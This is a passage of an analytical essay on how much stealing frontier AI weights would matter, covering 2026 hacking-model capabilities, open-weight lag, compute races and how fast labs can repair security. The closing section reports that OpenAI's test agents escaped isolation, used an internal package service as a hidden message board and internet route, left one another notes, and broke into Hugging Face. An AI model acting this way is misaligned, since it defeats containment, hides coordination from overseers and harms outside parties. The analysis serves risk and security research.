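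Nevo's argument works if $R$ stays constant, which is roughly true for some harms. In hacking, however, every repair raises $R$, so hacking is a good test of how far his argument applies. An unusually clear case occurred in 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic reported that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

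Mythos Preview's lead was especially large on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The model reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic noted that only one other model on the scoreboard had reached that level, on two flaws, and only with proprietary software built around the model. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks in June, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

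Anthropic gave the model to trusted organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and thought it was capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register to use their strongest hacking models.

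On September 17, CAISI, the American government's AI evaluator, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment on September 29, in which Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived and that GLM-5.3 shared Mythos Preview's strong ability to build complete attacks unaided. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

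Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in the result of that last comparison. The bypass rates also matter less than they seem to, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures compare it with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. By Z.ai's account, then, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Neither ExploitBench score can be compared with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41, because the benchmark tracks several milestones on the way to a working attack and the 21 covers only the last.

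The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder an attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

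In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's hacking index six to seven months earlier. How close this puts GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview depends on the date from which the lag is counted. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count back from October 23 and reach late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed outside Anthropic.

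Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "matching". Fasano and colleagues ask whether a model can build a whole attack without help, and GLM-5.3 can. The benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds. An attacker can make up for some of a weaker model's unreliability by trying again, except on problems the model never solves. A model that succeeds half as often as a stronger one may therefore be nearly as dangerous to a target that doesn't notice failed attempts.

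### What a thief would have gained

Sources disagree about which open-weight model first matched Mythos Preview. A thief who copied it on February 24, when Anthropic's staff first had it, would have stayed ahead of open-weight models for a little over eight months if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first, or about six months if GLM-5.3 was. Claude Fable 5 doesn't shorten that lead, because Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop customers from using it as a thief could use Mythos Preview.

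During those months, the thief could have searched the world's software for flaws before Glasswing's participants fixed them. Each flaw the thief found would have remained useful until someone else found it and the target received the fix, possibly long after the model had become ordinary.

Access gained in those months could also have lasted. In the SolarWinds compromise, the Russian operators planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations but used them to attack only about 200. Nevo points out that a person controlled each attack by hand. Labour may not have been the only limit, since the operators were choosing the targets they cared about, but a model that could run attacks by itself would have let them use many more of the backdoors.

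People disagree about how bad a leak of Mythos Preview's weights would have been. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes both and defends his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights that month. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been freely available for over a month and little had visibly changed.

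A run of critical vulnerabilities followed in October, including in PHP, the language behind many websites. By October 30, Lambert still largely held his view but had become nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in working with software, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for it.

GLM-5.3's release is a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been stolen in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had found thousands of the flaws that an attacker would have looked for. If GLM-5.3 did little harm at first, one reason may be that the delay gave defenders enough time. A public release also gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers, whereas a secret theft would have helped only the thief. Lambert thinks open models help to balance attack and defence.

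Lambert argues more convincingly that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to reach the victim, get something worth having and avoid detection. Those steps would also slow down a thief who had Mythos Preview. And a theft would probably have given far fewer people access to the model than the release he imagines, so there might have been few attacks, even if the targets were important.

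### The time defenders have to prepare

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025.

The shorter end comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. CAISI independently rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 at hacking.

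The longer end of the range comes from simulated company networks. In one of them, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

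These networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show what either model could do against a well-guarded company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It warned that the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps it had just seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

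Within weeks, open models had closed much of that gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 at building attacks, scoring 32% in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.3 then reached 54.4%, by Z.ai's own measurement.

A theft can take away nearly all the time defenders have to prepare. Defenders got Mythos Preview on April 7, about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights became available. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on February 24 and took two months to get it working would have been ready on April 24, leaving defenders only 17 days. If that work had taken only a few weeks, the thief would have been using the model before defenders got it.

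### Old models and new software

In September and October, GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models but could still break into an up-to-date web browser.

When a software maker repairs a flaw, the repair may be publicly visible for some time before it reaches users, and anyone who studies it can learn what the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on such repairs to Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The researchers gave the model the kind of information and budget that an unsophisticated hacker might have. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing per version. Each attempt was allowed 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers.

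It failed against Google's Chrome, on which the researchers also spent around $100,000. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The $1,000 figure leaves out a lot of preparation. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, and a gang would have to pay some of that the first time.

An old model doesn't run out of targets for this kind of attack, because each new fix reveals a new flaw. Finding thousands of old flaws, as Glasswing did, therefore can't by itself make a stolen copy harmless.

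Defenders can shorten the interval, though. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but a week is still several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed. The latest attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, repaired on October 27 after the researchers reported it. In the condition above, that repair raised $R$ for every holder of GLM-5.3 at once.

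### Wider access and better defences

The thief's advantage is exclusive only until other people have an equally capable model. The lags in hacking measure how long that takes. After that, the theft itself adds little, because a criminal who didn't steal the model can do much the same with one that anybody can download.

The danger to the public may well be greatest just after a stolen model has lost its competitive value, because victims then face more possible attackers and cheaper attacks. AISI estimated that one full attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

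Better defence reduces the danger. A July 2026 column published by Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argued that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors was an unwinnable battle, and that governments should instead prepare their systems for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Such preparation is sensible whatever happens to the weights. But if defenders need months to prepare, keeping the weights from attackers is still worthwhile even if it only delays them, say from February to August.

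A lab has reason to look for the vulnerabilities a thief could exploit only if it knows its weights were stolen. Because it still has the same weights, it can use them to search its customers' software and help fix what it finds before the thief gets there. Its findings will only roughly match the thief's, since the thief may have trained its copy further.

### Why biological threats last longer

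A model that finds a flaw in a browser such as Firefox can usually help write the repair, and Mozilla can deliver that repair to most users in days. Biology has no equally fast fix. A model that helped someone make a more dangerous pathogen might also help scientists design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others.

COVID-19 gives an idea of how long it takes to develop protection against a new pathogen. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public eleven months later, which was very fast for a new vaccine. By then the official worldwide death toll had passed 1.5 million. Open models now catch up with closed ones in less than eleven months, so a stolen model could be obsolete before the first protection against its misuse arrived. Governments can prepare some general protections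 in advance, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment, but those take years to put in place.

Much less public evidence is available on how open and closed models compare in biology than in hacking. CAISI (2026) found in July that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and pointed out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Refusal rates don't show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon, which takes materials and laboratory skill as well as information. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the hacking results.

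How much a theft matters in biology therefore depends on what open models can do. If their makers remove dangerous material from the training data, as some do, a stolen closed model might keep its advantage for much longer than seven months. If open models already give similar help, stealing a closed one adds little. Scott Alexander guesses that AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. If he is right, the loss of a current model would be survivable, but the danger from that copy wouldn't expire, because weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed as quickly as those in software.

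### Who stays exposed, and for how long

A criminal gang gets a temporary advantage from a stolen hacking model. Based on the 2026 figures, it would have perhaps four to eight months, minus the time it takes to get the model running, before other gangs could download something similar. It would keep the money and data it had taken by then.

A state would gain less from newly found vulnerabilities, because it probably has a stock of them already. Nevo notes that Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. The stolen model would be more useful to such a state for doing work that would otherwise require more people. That advantage also fades as open models improve, but a state is the kind of thief most likely to have secretly gained access in the meantime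 to networks it wants to reach years later.

How long potential victims remain in danger depends mostly on how quickly they install security fixes. Someone whose browser updates itself every week is exposed to an old model for days at a time. A water utility with control equipment it can't easily update may be exposed to the same model for as long as it keeps the equipment. Lambert thought that the trouble up to the end of October had mostly fallen on companies running large digital products, which are also the best able to respond.

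For the risk of a pandemic, the second-chance argument depends entirely on the stolen model being too weak to substantially help someone cause one, and a lab has to establish that before the theft.

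## How much a theft gains a rival with less computing power

A government that steals a model to win an AI race also needs chips, because without them even a model past the research-automation threshold is little help in building its successor. China, the thief most writers on the subject have in mind, has far fewer chips than the United States. The value of a theft therefore depends on how much that shortage slows China down.

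### Two steps to superintelligence

In an online debate, an AI safety researcher gave a numerical example of what a rival with less computing power gains from a theft. The leader has an AI agent that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a significantly better agent, and another four to use that agent to produce one that is basically superintelligent. The rival gets the first agent's weights, and the leader knows it. The rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Without the weights, it would first have needed about 18 months to build an equally good agent.

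At full speed, the leader reaches superintelligence in month 8. The rival gets there in month 40 with the stolen weights and in month 58 without them. So the theft gains the rival 18 months but still leaves it 32 months behind.

The leader may not want to go at full speed, however. It could spend some of its lead on safety testing, or on negotiating with the rival. Let $S$ be the months the leader needs for both steps, $k$ its computing power as a multiple of the rival's, and $L$ the months the rival would need to match the first agent by itself. After a theft the leader can delay by

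$$(k-1)\,S$$

months before the rival overtakes it. Without a theft it can delay by $(k-1)S+L$. The theft changes who arrives first only if the leader's delay falls between those two figures. The table keeps the eight months and the 18 months from the example and changes the computing ratio.

| Leader's computing power, as a multiple of the rival's | Rival arrives, with theft | Rival arrives, without theft | Months the leader can spare, with theft | Months the leader can spare, without theft |
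|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 26 | 0 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 30 | 4 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| 3 | 24 | 42 | 16 | 34 |
| 5 | 40 | 58 | 32 | 50 |
| 7 | 56 | 74 | 48 | 66 |

A leader with five times its rival's computing power would lose the race because of the theft only if it delayed for more than two and a half years. With twice the computing power, a year's delay would be enough.

An undetected theft is more dangerous here than the one in the example. If a leader with twice the rival's computing power didn't know about the theft, it would think it had 26 months to spare. If it sensibly spent 12 of those months on safety, it would arrive in month 20, four months after the rival.

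A larger research speed-up also makes the theft matter more. If the stolen agent were good enough to halve the time each step takes, the leader would need four months in all and the rival 20, so the leader could spare 16 months instead of 32. The rival would still save 18 months by stealing, but that would now be more than half of the lead the leader would have had without the theft. If the agent were instead weaker and each step took twice as long, the 18 months would be less than a quarter of that lead.

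These estimates assume that a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips does research at a fifth of the speed. If research speed rose only with the square root of computing power, the rival would finish about 18 months after a theft, and the leader could spare only ten months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives some reason to think that speed depends more strongly on computing power than that. In its model, a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as the best humans, speed up progress only 25-fold if computing power stays the same, because they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A thief short of chips would have fewer AI researchers, and they would still have to wait to run experiments.

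A computing advantage also can't protect a lab that thieves can rob twice. If the rival in the example also stole the leader's second agent in month 4, it would finish in month 24 instead of month 40.

### What the leader cannot know

The researcher who proposed the example worried about what the leader would do without knowing how fast the rival was progressing, but didn't expect the rival to win.

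The leader is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take between two and eight months. It knows less about the rival, and its 80% range for each of the rival's steps is five to 80 months. The researcher concludes that the leader has between five and 80 months before the rival reaches superintelligence, and that both sides think it "easily possible" that the rival will win.

The range of 5 to 80 months is a mistake, because it covers only one step and the rival has to take two. If the guess is equally wrong for both steps, the combined range is 10 to 160 months. The rival's estimate of the leader's progress should also double, from 1–16 months to 2–32 months.

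With the corrected ranges, the rival is less likely to finish first than the example suggests, but its chance is not negligible. The leader would put that chance at about 9% if each estimate followed a lognormal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the time) and the leader's errors about itself were unrelated to its errors about the rival. The chance would fall to about 2% if its errors about the first and second steps were also unrelated.

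Those odds apply to a leader working at full speed. If the leader put half its chips into safety work and so took twice as long, the 9% risk would rise to about 22%. Without the theft, the same slowdown would carry a risk of only about 4%.

The theft has this effect because it removes the most predictable part of the lead. The leader is fairly sure that the rival would need 12 to 24 months to match the first agent, and much less sure about everything after that. With the weights secure, a cautious leader could count on 12 months plus the ten that the rival would need at its fastest, or 22 in all. Putting half its chips into safety work would take 16 months, which fits. After the theft it can count on only ten. (The original example has 17 months and five, because of the same slip, but the difference of 12 months is right.)

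How much risk a leader accepts depends on what it thinks would happen if it lost the race. In the example, each government fears that the other's superintelligence would undermine its nuclear deterrent and overturn its political system, which it considers perhaps only slightly better than human extinction. Neither can verify a promise by the other to spend half its computing power on safety. A government with these fears might well refuse a 22% risk but accept a 4% one. Companies would have less at stake, but would still much prefer to build superintelligence first.

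### How large the computing gap is

The example's ratio of five to one matches AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024, which was that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Newer figures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Dan Wang likewise estimated America's capacity at roughly seven times China's in *America and China*, which he wrote for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency in November 2026.

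China's share of the world's AI computing power is uncertain, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China, and including it would raise the 5% share to between 7% and 8%.

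The gap between individual data centres can be even wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and from that estimated how many Huawei chips were inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

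New chips may widen the gap between America and China. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, so newer chips soon provide more computing power than all the older ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI says that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. China would be better placed in a later race. AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly.

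With a ratio of seven, the rival in the example arrives in month 56 even after a theft, which is reassuring. Wang also puts the American lead at six to nine months, so a theft may save the rival less than 18 months. If it saves eight, the rival would arrive in month 64 without the theft, and stealing the weights would make little difference to the race.

However, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has shown no clear tendency to grow. That is a problem for the reassurance above, because if a seventh of the computing power meant a seventh of the speed, China would fall behind by more than ten months every year. One explanation is that methods spread quickly. AI Futures Project describes companies in both countries constantly picking up one another's advances by reading papers, testing rival models and hiring away researchers. China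 also benefits from distillation, though nobody has measured how much.

Much of that help comes from models and methods that outsiders can see. It could end if the leader kept its best agent for internal research, as the leading company does in *AI 2027*, and then the shortage of chips would hurt the rival more. But the record of the past three years suggests taking the rows near the top of the table seriously.

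### Pooling chips in one project

A country's share of the world's chips is also a poor measure of what any one AI project can use. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If DeepSeek had stolen the agent in the example and raced Google with those resources, it would have needed ten years.

China would be a much stronger competitor if its government merged its companies' efforts. In the scenario, China pools chips that provide 10% of the world's computing power in one project, while the American leader has 15–20%. That reduces the leader's advantage to a factor of 1.5 to 2. In the table, such a rival arrives 12 to 16 months after a theft, and the leader can spare four to eight months.

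Those figures assume that China holds 15% of the world's computing power and pools two thirds of it. If it holds 10%, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, two thirds would be a little under 7%, and an American leader with 15–20% would have two to three times as much. The rival would then arrive between months 18 and 24, at least 32 months sooner than a rival with a seventh of the leader's computing power, which would arrive in month 56. In this example, pooling chips helps the rival more than the theft, which gains it 18 months.

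The theft may also make pooling chips more likely. A government that has stolen a frontier model would probably want few people to know, which is a reason to run it in one secure project. That project would need chips from everyone else. The reviewers of *AI 2027* saw no sign in the second half of 2026 that China had merged its companies in this way. Doing so would have drawbacks, since many of the chips now serve paying customers and sit in data centres far apart.

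American companies could pool their chips too. Five of them held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Merging even two of their research efforts would restore much of the leader's advantage, but this would take time and might require the government to force competitors together.

### Could theft make a race less dangerous?

A participant in the same debate doubted that theft would be so harmful. He thought computing power would probably matter more than algorithms or weights, though he was uncertain. He also thought races get worse when each side suspects the other of having a decisive model but can't check. For example, two countries might be equally far along, while each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be a disaster, each will invest more in case it is, and the other will notice and do the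 same. He therefore guessed that the best stable outcome might be for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

Theft is a bad way to arrange that access because only the thief learns anything. In the example, the rival would learn exactly how good the leader's agent was, but the leader would learn nothing about the rival's work, and its estimate for each of the rival's steps would still range from five to 80 months. Each side would have to see the other's best model before the 30% fear could disappear.

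The participant's comparison with counting nuclear warheads has another weakness. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing by building more, however many its opponent has, but a country that has a research agent's weights and chooses not to build on them may give its opponent a huge advantage. The participant accepted that the spread of such agents to more countries was an important argument against theft, because more of the world's chips could then go into making AI that improves itself.

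His other reason was that developers have less cause to rush if competitors can catch up almost at once. A related argument, made separately, is that better security could encourage a race, because winning is worth more and losing is more frightening when the loser can't soon steal the winner's model. Its proponent presented this as a possible side effect and did not claim that protecting weights does more harm than good.

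The AI industry's history offers little evidence that copying discourages a rush. For years, competitors have been only months behind the leading companies, yet the leaders have kept increasing the computing power they use for training. They may race because their lead is short, since a company that pauses for half a year could lose its customers.

Between governments, the argument depends on the loser still being able to steal after it has lost. That is plausible for an ordinary commercial model but much less so for superintelligence, which the winner could use to protect its own computers. A country that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently would therefore have nearly as much reason to race whether or not today's weights were secure.

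Another participant replied, more practically, that the question is when labs get very strong security, since getting it before a theft would leave the leader with more time and more to bargain with. The participant who favoured shared access doubted that any lab could keep out a determined state while thousands of employees needed access to its models. If he is right, governments may have to plan for rivals holding the same weights, and agreements about chips would matter more because chips are harder to copy than weights.

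### What a thief can do with few chips

A thief with few chips can still do harm with a stolen model. The shortage hampers the thief most in research and in serving large numbers of people. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the point about serving many people for countries in general, arguing that even if China's models matched America's on tests, America's larger stock of chips would let it use AI across far more of its economy.

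Surveillance needs fewer chips. Suppose a government used a stolen model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost under $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a large state easily could, even one with no hope of building its own frontier model. Such a state could also use the stolen model to develop narrow programs for weapons it already owns, such as software that flies drones, and the finished programs might run on very little hardware.

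The participant who thought computing power would decide the race also thought that a small group could do little harm with a stolen model. He argued that dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which is hard to hide, though he admitted he was confused about how much inference would really cost. He has since turned out to be wrong about hacking, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox showed, and Ord's point about inference costs hardly applies to a thief who needs only a few answers.

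Others in the debate objected that help with a biological weapon would take very little inference, and that a group would have no further use for the model once it had a recipe. The participant replied that he considered such attacks a vastly smaller risk than an AI that wanted to kill everyone, partly because killing all of humanity with a plague would take elaborate planning by people who didn't want to die themselves. Even if he is right about extinction, an attack that fell far short of it could kill millions of people, and a thief with a thousandth of the leader's computing power could get help with one as easily as a thief with a fifth.

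## Whether labs can repair their security before the next generation

A shortage of chips won't stop a thief who needs only a few dangerous answers from a stolen model, so a lab that has lost one model has to make sure it doesn't lose a more dangerous one. It has time to do that only if the months it takes to notice the theft ($n$) and then to make the same kind of theft fail (the repair time, $r$) add up to less than the time until it has a model whose theft would be decisive ($T$). This is the timing condition of the second-chance argument, $n+r<T$.

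### Three illustrations

The numbers in these cases are invented. In each case, the decisive model is 18 months away and the lab finishes a new generation every four months.

In one hypothetical case, an intruder copies the weights with an engineer's stolen password. The lab notices after a month, then takes two months to introduce hardware security keys and require a second person's approval for every transfer of weights. These changes close the intruder's way in 15 months before the lab finishes its next generation of models.

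**A multi-year rebuilding.** The attackers got in through compromised hardware, so the lab has to replace it and redesign its data centres. The lab again notices after a month, but the work takes 30 months and finishes 13 months too late. By then, the same attackers could have stolen seven more generations. The lab could still meet the condition by pausing development for more than 13 months, which would push $T$ back, but it would lose its lead unless its competitors paused too.

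A lab that never notices a theft won't start a repair, so how quickly it could have made one doesn't matter. But if the lab happens to replace the compromised system in month ten as part of a routine upgrade, the thief still loses access. Unlike work that waits for a warning, scheduled security work can therefore stop a thief nobody has discovered.

### When progress speeds up

Faster progress makes a stolen model obsolete sooner, but it also brings the decisive model closer. Suppose that at the present pace, others will surpass the stolen copy in six months and the lab will have the decisive model in 18. The lab needs three months to notice the theft and nine to repair its security. The table shows how the lab's margin, the months left after the repair, changes with the pace of progress.

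| Pace of AI progress | Months until others surpass the copy | Months until the decisive model | Margin if repairs still take nine months | Margin if repairs speed up equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 4 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Twice | 3 | 9 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

If AI development moves twice as fast, the lab finishes its repairs three months after the next generation arrives. Even if AI also halves the repair time, the lab finishes only six weeks early instead of six months, because it still takes three months to notice the theft.

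OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That should help with finding flaws and reading logs, but it would help less with replacing hardware or vetting staff. If AI can't speed up half of the nine months of work, the lab in the example would miss its deadline by about three weeks if the pace of progress doubles.

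### A thief who comes back

A thief who keeps access to a lab's models can replace each outdated copy. If they steal the lab's best model every six months, their newest copy is never more than six months old, and three months old on average. After two years, a thief who stole only once would have a two-year-old copy.

The thief also has to get each copy working. If that takes two months and the thief steals a new copy every six months, the model in use is two months old at first, eight months old just before it is replaced, and five months old on average. A rival whose own models trail the lab's by seven months would then gain only about two months on average. If it stole a copy every month, it would gain four and a half months.

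A thief who steals more often gives the lab more chances to notice. If each theft carries an independent 30% risk of detection, the thief gets away with four in a row about 24% of the time. On average, the lab catches the thief 14 months after the first theft if the thefts are six months apart, and a little over two months after it if they are a month apart.

But the risk may not be the same each time. A spy with a well-hidden way in may run little extra risk by using it again. The spy could also wait inside the network and take nothing until the lab finishes the model the spy wants. In that case, it doesn't matter how quickly the weights of earlier models lose their value.

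### How long repairs take

No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so there is no record of how long a lab takes to recover from one. The best available way to estimate that time is to look at what the repairs would involve.

RAND describes SL2 as mostly applying the industry's best practices everywhere. At SL3, a lab keeps the weights on dedicated machines, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four, and SL5 for eight. From SL4 upwards, the lab can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

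In 2024 RAND thought labs could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It generally advised labs to finish one level before investing in the next, but said a lab that had to move up several levels within a few years might need to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones.

One of those measures is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024, RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. The following year, Brundage wrote that, by all accounts, the available versions still couldn't handle production-size models.

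The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about how much security would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures could stop every attacker, in which case a lab might finish its repairs in months. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If they are right, a lab can only make theft slower and riskier, however quickly it makes repairs.

The Center for AI Safety's more recent *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that it will take years to make computer security strong enough to contain AI systems reliably. Containing a model is different from protecting its weights from theft, but both require a lab to control what leaves its network.

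Developers release new models much faster than that. In 2026 Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, and Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in 111 days. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an update to two GPT-6 models on October 7, GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, although updates and specialised versions like these don't each count as a generation. If a generation takes two to four months, a developer releases three to six in the year Dean allows for reaching SL5.

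### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's security commitments become stricter as its models become more dangerous. A model reaches the highest risk category for hacking, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

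In the framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" at that level, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Specifying standards is much easier than meeting them, so the promise, read literally, doesn't guarantee time for a long rebuild of its security.

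OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026 that its next model, Astra, might be Critical, and confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on September 1. By October 26, less than three months after the first warning, it was publishing an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI delayed some of the work on Astra, but it didn't have time for the kind of rebuilding that RAND describes for the higher security levels.

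Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists some of OpenAI's protections for weights, including encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and limiting what models can send out. The first two appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and below. Blockport gives only a brief summary, so OpenAI may well do more.

### What OpenAI learned from its escaped agents

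In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's agents got past the controls isolating them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had to stop its models from breaking out of their test systems, which was the closest thing to a public test of how quickly a lab can repair its security.

OpenAI's agents used an internal service for fetching software packages both as a message board and as a route to the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began a security response the next day. But it didn't discover the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Hugging Face had announced four days earlier that someone was attacking it.

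OpenAI staff said the agents had been leaving one another notes for months before the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the work it considered riskiest.

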